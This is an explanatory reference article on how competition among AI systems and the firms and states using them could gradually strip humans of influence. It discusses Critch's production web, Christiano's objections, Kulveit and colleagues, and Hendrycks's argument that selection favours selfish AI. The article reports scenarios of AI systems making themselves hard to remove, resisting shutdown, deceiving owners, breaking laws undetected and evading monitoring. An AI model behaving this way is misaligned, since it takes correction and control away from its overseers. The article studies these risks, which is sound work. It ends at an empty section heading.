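# Competition among AI systems and the loss of human control

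## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies now sell AI systems that write software, answer customers and advise officials, and they compete for buyers, computing power and investment. The buyers compete as well, and a bank or an army that hands a task to an AI system may gain on a rival that leaves the task to people. The question here is whether many competing AI systems, each doing roughly what some person or organisation wants, can leave humans without influence over the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named a slow loss of this kind in the title of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns a different case, in which a single system escapes its makers and seizes power.

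### What people could lose

"Losing control to AI" can mean at least four things. Humans might stop making routine decisions, as when a bank lets software approve its mortgages. Most humans might lose influence to a few, which is called power concentration. All humans might lose influence, including company owners and heads of government. Or humans might die out. Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings, although the first can happen without the others.

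Keeping them apart requires a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. Under this definition, control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at some level. The paper gives the example of a delivery company, which gets parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses for punctuality, without steering the trucks. The driver controls the truck without having designed the brakes.

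The bank's directors stand where the delivery company stands. They have given up the single loan decision and may still decide what kind of lender the bank is to be. For that, by the conditions Chin and colleagues list, the directors must be able to change their goals, to see how the lending is going, to choose a response and carry it out, and to muster enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. The goals that the software pursues must also fit the bank's own. If the bank has dismissed everyone who understood mortgages, the directors can still announce a new policy, but they can no longer tell whether the software follows it. Delegation can also work out well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, makes the point that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. (Alignment here means that an AI system does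 what a given person or organisation wants. In the bank's case the wants are the directors', which may not be the borrowers'.)

In this reference, human influence means people's ability to change what large systems such as markets and governments do, whether or not they direct each decision. This is a weaker condition than control. Strikers who force a government to amend a bill have influence even if they do not get the bill they wanted. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as a success for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority. People measured the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. If people could no longer do anything like this, they would have lost influence, even if they lived comfortably.

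A lasting loss of human influence is disempowerment. It is relative if humans keep a smaller share of influence than before, and absolute if they can no longer protect their basic interests. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, divides the subject differently, by what people are deprived of:

- Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach whose players consent to the training has power over the players but does not dominate them.
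- Incapacitation means that they lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A well-fed population with no say in anything is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The reverse is true of a population starved by a human tyrant, because under Bales's definition even a single dictator's whims count as human influence over civilisation. The definition therefore separates power concentration from the loss of influence by all humans. This distinction may matter little to the dictator's subjects, although people can bargain with a human ruler or outlive one.

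Bales also distinguishes extinction from disenfranchisement. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many decisions. Disenfranchisement removes that safeguard, which makes extinction more likely but not certain.

Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Two of the paper's footnotes allow that many systems with narrow goals, none of them aiming at control, might together produce the same result, but Bales leaves that possibility for another paper. This report is about that possibility. Humans can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. In an example from Chin and colleagues, if litigants swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges lose the ability to establish facts, but no AI system gains it.

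### Two firms and a fine

Competing firms can arrive at a result that none of them wants. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, handling insurance claims with AI. Each decides whether to keep human review of the AI system's decisions. Review catches mistakes but takes time and adds to the wage bill. If only one firm drops review, it undercuts the other and takes its customers. If both drop it, neither gains customers, price competition cancels out the savings, and the mistakes remain. The figures below are invented profits, with firm A's first.

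| Firm A | Firm B | Profits without a fine | Profits with a fine of 2 for dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps review | keeps review | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| keeps review | drops review | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| drops review | keeps review | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| drops review | drops review | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If there is no fine and B keeps review, firm A earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A earns 1 more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both drop review and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 1 that a firm gives up by keeping review is a small example of an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to keep an AI system aligned and humans in charge.

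A fine of 2 reverses the choice. If B keeps review, A now earns 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it; if B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep review, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect if the regulator always collected it. If the regulator catches only one offender in three, a fine of 2 costs each offender an average of 2/3, which is less than 1, so both firms drop review again.

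The fine must also apply to both firms. If only A's country imposes it, A keeps review and earns 1 while B drops review and earns 4. A's government could then raise A's profit from 1 to 2 by repealing the fine. People call this temptation, which each government faces in turn, a race to the bottom between jurisdictions (territories with their own law).

The example's conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. Replacing people with AI is not always profitable. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna slowed its hiring after an AI assistant took over routine customer service, then committed to rehiring staff when quality fell in the harder cases. In the table, the firms themselves regret the outcome, so both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. If the last row instead gave each firm 3.5 when both drop review, the firms would have no reason to want a rule. The claimants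 might want one, but the table leaves out their interests.

### Two senses of equilibrium

When both firms have dropped review, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. This is an equilibrium in game theory. In the study of populations, the word means a mix of types that has stopped changing.

The difference appears when many firms replace the two, and each competes with a rival drawn at random. If x is the share of firms that keep review, then without a fine a firm that keeps it earns on average 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x. A firm that drops it earns 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x, again 1 more. Each type is assumed to grow in proportion to its profit, because profitable firms expand and others copy them. If 90 per cent of firms keep review at the start, they earn 2.8 each and the rest earn 3.8. After one round, the share keeping review is about 87 per cent, and it continues to fall towards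 zero. The average profit across all firms, 2 + x, falls with it from 2.9 towards 2.

Suppose that every firm keeps review. The mix of firms then does not change, because there is no firm without review to expand or be copied, so this is an equilibrium in the population sense. It is not an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, because any single firm could gain by dropping review, and the state ends once one does. So when someone calls a state an equilibrium, it helps to ask which sense they mean and whether a small disturbance would end it. If every firm that drops review pays the fine of 2, firms that keep review earn 1 more than the others, and their share grows instead.

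### When there is selection

The managers in the population version don't have to reason about their rivals. They can find a practice by chance, and it will spread if it gives them an advantage. This is competitive selection, the process by which AI systems, or the firms and states using them, spread or disappear according to how well they do against rivals. It requires the same three conditions as natural selection.

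The first is variation among the AI systems on the market, which differ in price, training, instructions and how often they stop to ask a person. Only the last difference matters directly for human review. If every system asked equally often, competition could not favour the ones that ask less. A legal minimum for how often systems must ask works partly by removing this difference.

There must also be heredity, which means that later systems resemble the earlier ones they derive from. A company can put exact copies of a model's weights, the numbers set in training, on thousands of machines. A new model may inherit more loosely, through a training recipe or a prompt that the company reuses. Systems that share such features form a lineage. A model built from scratch on a new recipe may inherit very little, and past success is then less useful for predicting what comes next.

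Differential reproduction means that some variants leave more copies than others because of a particular trait. In a market, a system that wins customers runs in more copies, and its revenue pays for successors. Competition selects a trait only if the trait helps the system win those customers. If a system sells well only because its maker also owns a popular phone, its traits spread with it, but competition has not selected them.

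In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) pointed out that, unlike in biology, designers can alter an artificial organism on purpose and pass the improvement directly to its successors. They called this Lamarckian, after the naturalist who believed that a giraffe which stretched its neck would have longer-necked young, and they expected it to make evolution much faster. Lamarckian inheritance does not determine who or what selects the systems that get copied. Writers on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that themselves reproduce with variation, disagree about whether humans will keep making that choice, as breeders do, or whether selection will happen in an open environment that no one directs.

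### Earlier versions of the idea

Samuel Butler proposed the main idea in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he argued that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Humans would keep improving machines because it served them, until the machines were in charge and probably treated humans well, as humans treat horses and dogs. In Bales's terms, Butler foresaw disenfranchisement without incapacitation. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude to machines has already begun.

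Farmer and Belin thought people would first modify artificial organisms for some commercial purpose, to the benefit of both. They expected economic and political pressure to then push the organisms towards abilities equal or superior to human ones, perhaps bringing them into competition with humans. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that under such competition, play, art and perhaps consciousness might use more resources than they bring in, so that minds without them would multiply faster. As a remedy, Bostrom considered a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

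In the Slate Star Codex essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) generalised the point to arms races, scientific research and politics. He argued that whenever competitors can gain by sacrificing a value they share, those who sacrifice it prosper and the others copy them or die out. The competitors end up as evenly matched as before, but the value is gone. This is the two-firm game with more players and no regulator. The claim is too broad because it assumes nearly perfect competition. A firm with loyal customers, a patent or a large cash reserve can bear an extra cost for decades, and many do. How much of this slack remains among AI developers and the firms that use their products is an empirical question.

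### The competitors in late 2026

Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 per cent of the enterprise market for access to large language models, the text-generating systems that other businesses build into their own products. These three companies still lead in late 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them partly by publishing weights that anyone can download. Far more firms and public bodies use these models than develop them. The three big suppliers are few enough for a regulator to deal with each directly, and they decide much of what the models are like. But it is mostly their customers who make the choice in the two-firm game, whether a person still checks the result.

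## The case that competition displaces humans even when AI systems obey

A customer who stops checking an AI system's work can lose influence even if the system does everything the customer asks. Some researchers argue that humanity as a whole could lose influence in the same way, as people compete using many AI systems that each follow instructions. Their critics mainly doubt that systems that really served their owners would let this happen.

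### Goals that can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many messages and keeping the ones that work, because the results can be measured quickly. It is harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Success at that can't be measured quickly, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Machine learning searches through enormous numbers of options for those that score well, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps less with goals that are hard to measure.

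Institutions then apply this power to stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or a low crime rate. An AI system told to cut reported burglaries can prevent burglaries, or it can make them tedious to report. People notice the trick and forbid it, and such fixes work for a while, but Christiano expects them to fail once society becomes too complicated for people to follow without help. AI systems then have to make the fixes too, and they pursue measurable targets of their own. A country that sharply slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, so informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and there may never be a time when everyone agrees that it has.

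Each system in this story meets its target, but Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. A system that makes burglaries hard to report is not trying to do what the police chief wants. Christiano later added that power-seeking by such systems is the main way the situation would become permanent. "Obeying" can mean hitting the stated target or serving the person who stated it, and his essay supports the argument only for systems that obey in the first sense.

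### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) centres on competition between firms. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors. The story begins when software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's cash flows, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Firms automate one layer of management after another, sometimes including the chief executive, and firms that don't automate fall behind their competitors.

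The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals. They begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Together the firms make everything they need, so they could keep running even if every other company closed. Critch calls the group the production web. One member adapts the assistant to do software engineering, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

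People still buy from the web and its goods are very cheap, so it is hard to bring a legal case under American antitrust policy, which focuses mainly on harm to consumers. The firms stop waiting for banks and pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves auditors little to trace. Even the worried board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that something is badly wrong, the web supplies their basic needs and defends its facilities well. The firms no longer have to keep anyone content, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

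Critch then retells the story with the roles exchanged, and the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and the others follow or fall behind. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because the outcome does not depend on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant has both properties. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member out of the restaurant while the others go.

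In Critch's account, the pressure to produce keeps firms on course. It works as a control loop, like a thermostat. When one firm keeps its human managers, faster firms take its business, and the economy returns to its path. Making a single company's AI safer, or shutting it down, would therefore change which firms are involved but little else. Critch wants developers to build AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalise people, but also wants measures that lower the pressure on all firms at once.

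A reader's comment on the post objects that nearly every step assumes an efficient economy, which is also the weakness of Alexander's essay. Customers can turn against a company that dismisses its staff. This objection affects how fast humans are displaced more than whether they are. If firms that are slow to adopt AI lose even a little business each year, the loop continues, but governments and voters have decades to notice.

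### Where would an obedient firm spend its money?

Christiano made a more damaging objection in the discussion under the post. He accepted that competition would push firms to automate and to reinvest most of their earnings. A firm whose AI served its shareholders would do this as well as any other. But the earnings would still belong to the shareholders, and Christiano asked where such a firm would use its resources against their interests. If food and oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want some, and an AI chief executive that served them would work as hard to secure these as to build factories. It could also explain to the board what was coming.

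Critch answered that competition removes those conversations. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' corrections keep it close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so as rivals gain, the directors tell the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. As with human review in the two-firm game, every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on it, and antitrust law makes agreements among competitors harder.

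Christiano considers an AI that keeps directors happy with each decision while drifting from what they really want a clear case of misalignment, and he sees preventing this as the purpose of alignment research. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, which a board can give up gradually. They therefore disagree partly about what "alignment" means and partly about how much a firm gains by leaving its owners out of decisions.

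Christiano thinks an investor gains very little by saving more than others. Suppose that the average investor saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, spending the rest on the things you care about. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The figure depends on how one models growth. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, and your share falls by less than a third. Either way, you are thousands of times richer than at the start, and ordinary taxes on heavy savers could cancel the loss of share.

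Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run but worried about the early years. In Critch's example, two countries both want to preserve human values. One develops a business culture that cares only about speed and output, but the change is too gradual to alarm either government. That country pulls ahead, and the other lets the same culture in to keep up. Critch added that people who simply want influence will often invest in the fastest companies, whatever those companies value.

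Christiano asked why the ruthless culture would be ahead in the first place, since people who care about other things can also automate and invest. He also doubted that producers in rival countries would cooperate with each other better than their governments do. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold its methods. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two firms could make that deal, including two that served their shareholders faithfully. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, but it doesn't refute Critch's account of the board meetings, which requires only that human checking take time and that time be worth money.

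Another participant in the discussion argued that the few governments with the largest economies could stop the process, because they have regulated companies over much smaller dangers and honest AI advisers would warn them of this one. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more this century that two or more cultures would lose control over technology by competing with each other, until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most. These figures are personal judgements and are not based on a model.

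The two men disagreed less about whether people could reverse such a change. In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a society that has made a collective system of AI workers much more powerful than its people. The system could stop anyone who tried to undo the change, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AI systems by then, would not want it undone.

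### Systems that needed people

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from firms to the state and culture. Their paper makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it so partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three run on human work and thought.
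3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may in the end be unable to keep themselves alive.

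Much of the argument depends on the idea that economies and governments serve people because they need them. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and what they buy with their wages influences what other firms produce. Workers can also strike, leak documents or refuse to do something they find wrong. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to obey. Nobody had to design these checks, and they have existed for so long that it is easy to give elections and laws all the credit for making institutions serve people.

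The idea has some historical support. Introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, Wiblin notes that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution. States then had new reasons to want a healthy and educated workforce. But literacy, cities and cheap printing spread in the same period and also helped people organise, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of these mattered most.

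In the economy, AI systems would displace humans by replacing workers. Earlier machines pushed people into jobs that machines could not do, but an AI system that learns new jobs as quickly as people do would take those jobs too. Firms would adopt it because it is cheaper than workers and because their rivals have it. Wages would become a smaller part of total income, and wage earners' spending would influence a smaller part of production. People might still live better than before, in which case their disempowerment would be relative. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses, trading mostly with each other, outbid people for the land and energy people need to live.

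Until recently, every story, custom or political slogan depended on people to create it and pass it on, so a custom that left its followers starving tended to disappear along with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI removes this limit on culture, because AI systems can write most of what people read, keep them company, and pass ideas to one another. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which doubts much of the paper, calls this a great point. A belief that made people useless as workers would once have badly harmed a society, but it would do much less harm to one that no longer relied on their work.

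In government, AI systems take over the work of officials, police and soldiers. Politicians still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Governments also face competitive pressure, because one that insists on slow human deliberation may fear that its rivals will outpace it economically or on the battlefield.

### A state that lives on AI profits

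In the paper's clearest example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, and little from taxing its citizens' labour, has less reason to care whether those citizens have a say. Suppose, for illustration, that a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from wages, and a general strike halves wages for a year. The government loses 40 units, so it has to negotiate. If wages bring in only 5 units, the same strike costs it 2.5. It would lose far more if the AI companies moved abroad, so it listens to them.

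Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources and need little from their people. Many of these states are autocracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so working institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn. The comparison may also understate the risk, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army, and many bring in foreign workers to do the rest. No state has yet managed without human labour, so the central claim is hard to test on past cases.

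Much then depends on whom the government's AI systems obey. In an online exchange with Davidson, Kulveit argued that they may serve the state as an institution, in which case its officials end up approving decisions they did not shape. Or they may serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, a change that both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why the officials would not see their own displacement coming and change the systems' instructions, and why AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit reasoned that leaders already have less control over large institutions than it appears. His example was Britain's tax authority, which carries the king's name although the king no longer has a say in what it collects.

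Duvenaud uses monarchy in the same way, asking in the interview with Wilbin how kings who began by owning everything ended up as figureheads with little room to manoeuvre. But in England, Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost the throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to their predecessors. The example shows that legal title can outlast real power, but it gives less support to the claim that rulers lose power without noticing.

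### Do losses spread, or does strength?

The three domains influence one another. Companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying and media, which may win them laws that make them richer still. If people come to believe that AI judges better than humans, voters will object less when officials hand decisions to AI. People can normally use one domain to correct problems in another, as when voters demand unemployment benefits after a crash. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this remedy weakens when all three domains depend less on people at the same time. For example, a state that depends on taxes from a few AI companies is in a weak position to restrain them.

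Davidson asked why economies, states and cultures, if they reinforce one another and all now serve people tolerably well, would not keep each other that way. People who remained rich could pay for culture that suited them and elect governments that protected their wealth. (Whether owning AI companies would keep people rich is a separate dispute.) David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, agreed that culture and the economy are tightly linked but replied that they can go wrong together just as easily. He worried most about a culture that comes to favour handing as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible.

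Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. This reduces their influence over the state by 5 points, which reduces their influence over the economy by another 2.5, and so on. Because each loss is half the size of the one before, the losses level off at a total of 20 points. If each loss were instead 1.2 times as large as the one before, the losses would grow until people had almost no influence left. Gains would feed back in the same way, so feedback amplifies a change in either direction. Krueger can argue that automation causes the first loss, and Davidson can argue that people have strong reasons to resist. Neither estimated the size of each loss relative to the one before, which determines whether the losses stop.

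Krueger also described how people in power might knowingly accept the loss of control. A leader could trade away the long-term future for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI system would do as it likes with everything the leader controlled. Others would then have to match the leader's short-term gains or drop out. Davidson asked why the leader would not choose an AI system that kept representing the leader's interests. Krueger answered that such a system may perform much worse. Developers might know how to build AI that serves its owner faithfully and still choose something else, because the alignment tax (the performance lost by making a system aligned) is too high for anyone in a race to accept.

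That answer is plausible, but it concedes that the AI systems that end up in charge no longer serve the people who installed them. Davidson concluded that the danger is better described as competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. Kulveit disagrees. He holds that the convincing versions of the argument work even when each AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. For that to be right, each developer or institution must get what it asks for while people in general lose influence. The two-firm game shows that this can happen once. The two sides still disagree most about whether it can continue until the loss is lasting, with honest AI systems warning their owners at every step.

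### Resistance and short-sighted government

Davidson's question assumes that people will resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticises writers on gradual disempowerment for leaving this resistance out. According to the paper, they extend present trends as if technical progress would continue without interruption, and they describe only feedback loops that make the danger worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technologies have provoked strikes, political movements and bans.

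Jedlička's remedy is to name the social mechanisms, meaning recurrent causes that work through what people believe and do. One is the self-fulfilling expectation, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it before it does. Other mechanisms include movements and counter-movements, early choices that become hard to undo, differences in how fast countries adopt AI, and people's resentment of threats to their freedom. Any of these could slow, divert or reverse the process. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

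Jedlička's criticism applies better to some papers than to others. The most explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" that Jedlička quotes comes from Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, not from *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does discuss resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue there that AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to organise. A narrower criticism still holds: opposition often grows as harm grows, but their account gives little reason for it to do so. Jedlička also borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The obvious reply comes from Critch's walkers, since a country that stays outside may watch its rivals go in. Jedlička claims that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, and these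 include violent ones, so resistance may not end well.

Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, from March 2026, had already proposed a different social mechanism. ("Post-AGI" refers to a time after AI has matched humans across most intellectual work.) It starts from governments' habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow structural dangers. AI systems that choose what officials and voters see will favour whatever holds attention, so budgets follow the latest outrage. Each crisis uses up money and staff that would have gone to prevention. Experts who could forecast slow dangers, such as economists, leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work. With fewer experts, officials hand more decisions to AI, and the values that developers built into those systems stay fixed while people's own values change. Eventually, although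 people still vote and legislatures still pass budgets, institutions lack the expertise to contest what the AI systems recommend.

Sahoo simulated this with a set of linked equations. In the simulation, human capacity fell past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with measures such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems. Sahoo infers that such measures only delay the loss, and instead recommends deliberate inefficiency, with constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate on important decisions themselves, even if AI would decide faster. The dates deserve little trust because they depend on the rates Sahoo assumed for the loss of expertise and the growth of delegation.

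The mechanism is believable, and it explains how a government could lose control without anyone intending it. But it has the same fault that Jedlička found in earlier accounts: every feedback loop in it worsens the loss of control. Sahoo's own premise suggests a loop that might not. If governments respond to whatever is most visible, they would act when an AI system wrongly cut off thousands of pensions.

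## The case that markets breed self-serving AI, and the reply that AI is domesticated

In the arguments so far, people lose influence through what they hand over to AI systems, even if the systems themselves don't change. Some writers expect competition to change the systems too. If firms keep copying whichever AI systems do best against rivals, the systems in use may come to protect and extend their own position, even though nobody asked them to. Hendrycks (2023) argued this in detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that most dogs are friendly.

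### Hendrycks's two premises

In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise let developers decide what their systems are like. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. It would not help much if some developers built considerate systems, because others would build less considerate ones and outcompete them. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. In later lecture slides, he states more bluntly that some misalignment is inevitable given natural selection (Hendrycks, 2024).

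AI systems easily meet the minimum conditions for selection (variation, heredity and differential reproduction), which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Even a model that a company trains from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. But a population can meet all three conditions while selection barely affects it. Hendrycks argues that selection will be strong partly because AI systems could go through a great many generations in one human lifetime, but mainly because of competition.

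In one of the paper's stories, a company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it earns more whenever a crime is profitable and goes undetected, and other companies copy the approach. Whether this happens depends on enforcement, as it did with the fine for dropping human review.

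Hendrycks also finds support in the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the rules by which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Large language models then turned out to have abilities, some dangerous, that their makers had not foreseen. At each step developers gave up some understanding in return for performance, so competition can outweigh a safety property that engineers value. This is too weak to establish the first premise, and it gives little support to the second, because AlphaZero did not spread by being hard to understand.

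### What "selfish" means when nobody intends anything

Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Lions know nothing about genes, but the killing persists because males that cared for every cub would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" in this sense when it spreads an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others, even if no feeling or intention is involved.

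Suppose two AI assistants do the same office work. Staff can switch off the first at any time, but payroll and scheduling have come to depend on the second, so removing it would stop work for a week. When money is short, the manager drops the first. After enough rounds of cuts, most of the remaining assistants will be hard to remove, even if no designer or assistant intended this. Hendrycks expects similar results for systems that merely appear useful, and for systems that acquire money and influence, since both help them carry out their owners' tasks and so win more customers.

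But the definition covers much more than this. Hendrycks says that an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which gives a shorter version of the argument, applies the word even to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. A system can be selfish in these ways while doing exactly what its owner wants, and in that sense of the word the argument's conclusion is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues. The more alarming conclusion, that AI systems will deceive their owners and resist shutdown, follows only if selection favours those particular traits.

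Natural selection also produces cooperation. Animals help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and some return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of cooperation would protect people. AI systems are not related to us. Even selfish humans need other people to get things done, but a sufficiently capable AI system might not.

### An equation that leaves out the breeder

To show that selection does not depend on biology, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and w is the number of copies a system leaves, the equation is:

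Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures changes that occur during copying, as when a developer alters the trait in the next version.

Suppose half of all office assistants are hard to remove (z = 1) and half are easy to remove (z = 0). The hard ones leave 1.2 copies each and the easy ones leave 1. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the first term is about 0.045, and the share that is hard to remove rises from 50 per cent to about 54.5. If buyers insist on easy removal and the hard ones leave only 0.8 copies each, their share falls to about 44 per cent instead. Even if the hard ones still leave 1.2 copies each, the developer could get much the same result by making one in five of those copies easy to remove. The second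 term is then about −0.11, which more than cancels the first.

The equation therefore applies equally well to a wild virus and a pedigree spaniel. It describes the result of unequal copying, whoever or whatever causes it. Hendrycks's critics think the truth of the second premise depends on that cause.

### "Evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that no one directs. Drawing on decades of experiments with digital evolution, the three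 argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

Such systems would not have to be clever. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, points out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. The three authors therefore regard human-level intelligence as an arbitrary threshold. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, they suggest that a more critical milestone may be when AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity.

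They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because AI systems can inherit acquired traits. Farmer and Belin made this point about artificial organisms in 1991, and there are now working examples. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, a method that lets an AI agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. If an operator starts ten new agents from the saved result, all ten begin with what the first one learned.

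AI developers can also borrow ready-made parts. They can take an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and attach it to another copy of the model, or merge two models into one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) likens borrowing ready-made code to how bacteria pass genes to one another. In hospitals, one species of bacteria can pass antibiotic resistance to another, so killing off the first species does not get rid of the resistance. A trait that helped AI agents evade monitoring could likewise outlast the lineage in which it first appeared.

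### How a breeder could lose control

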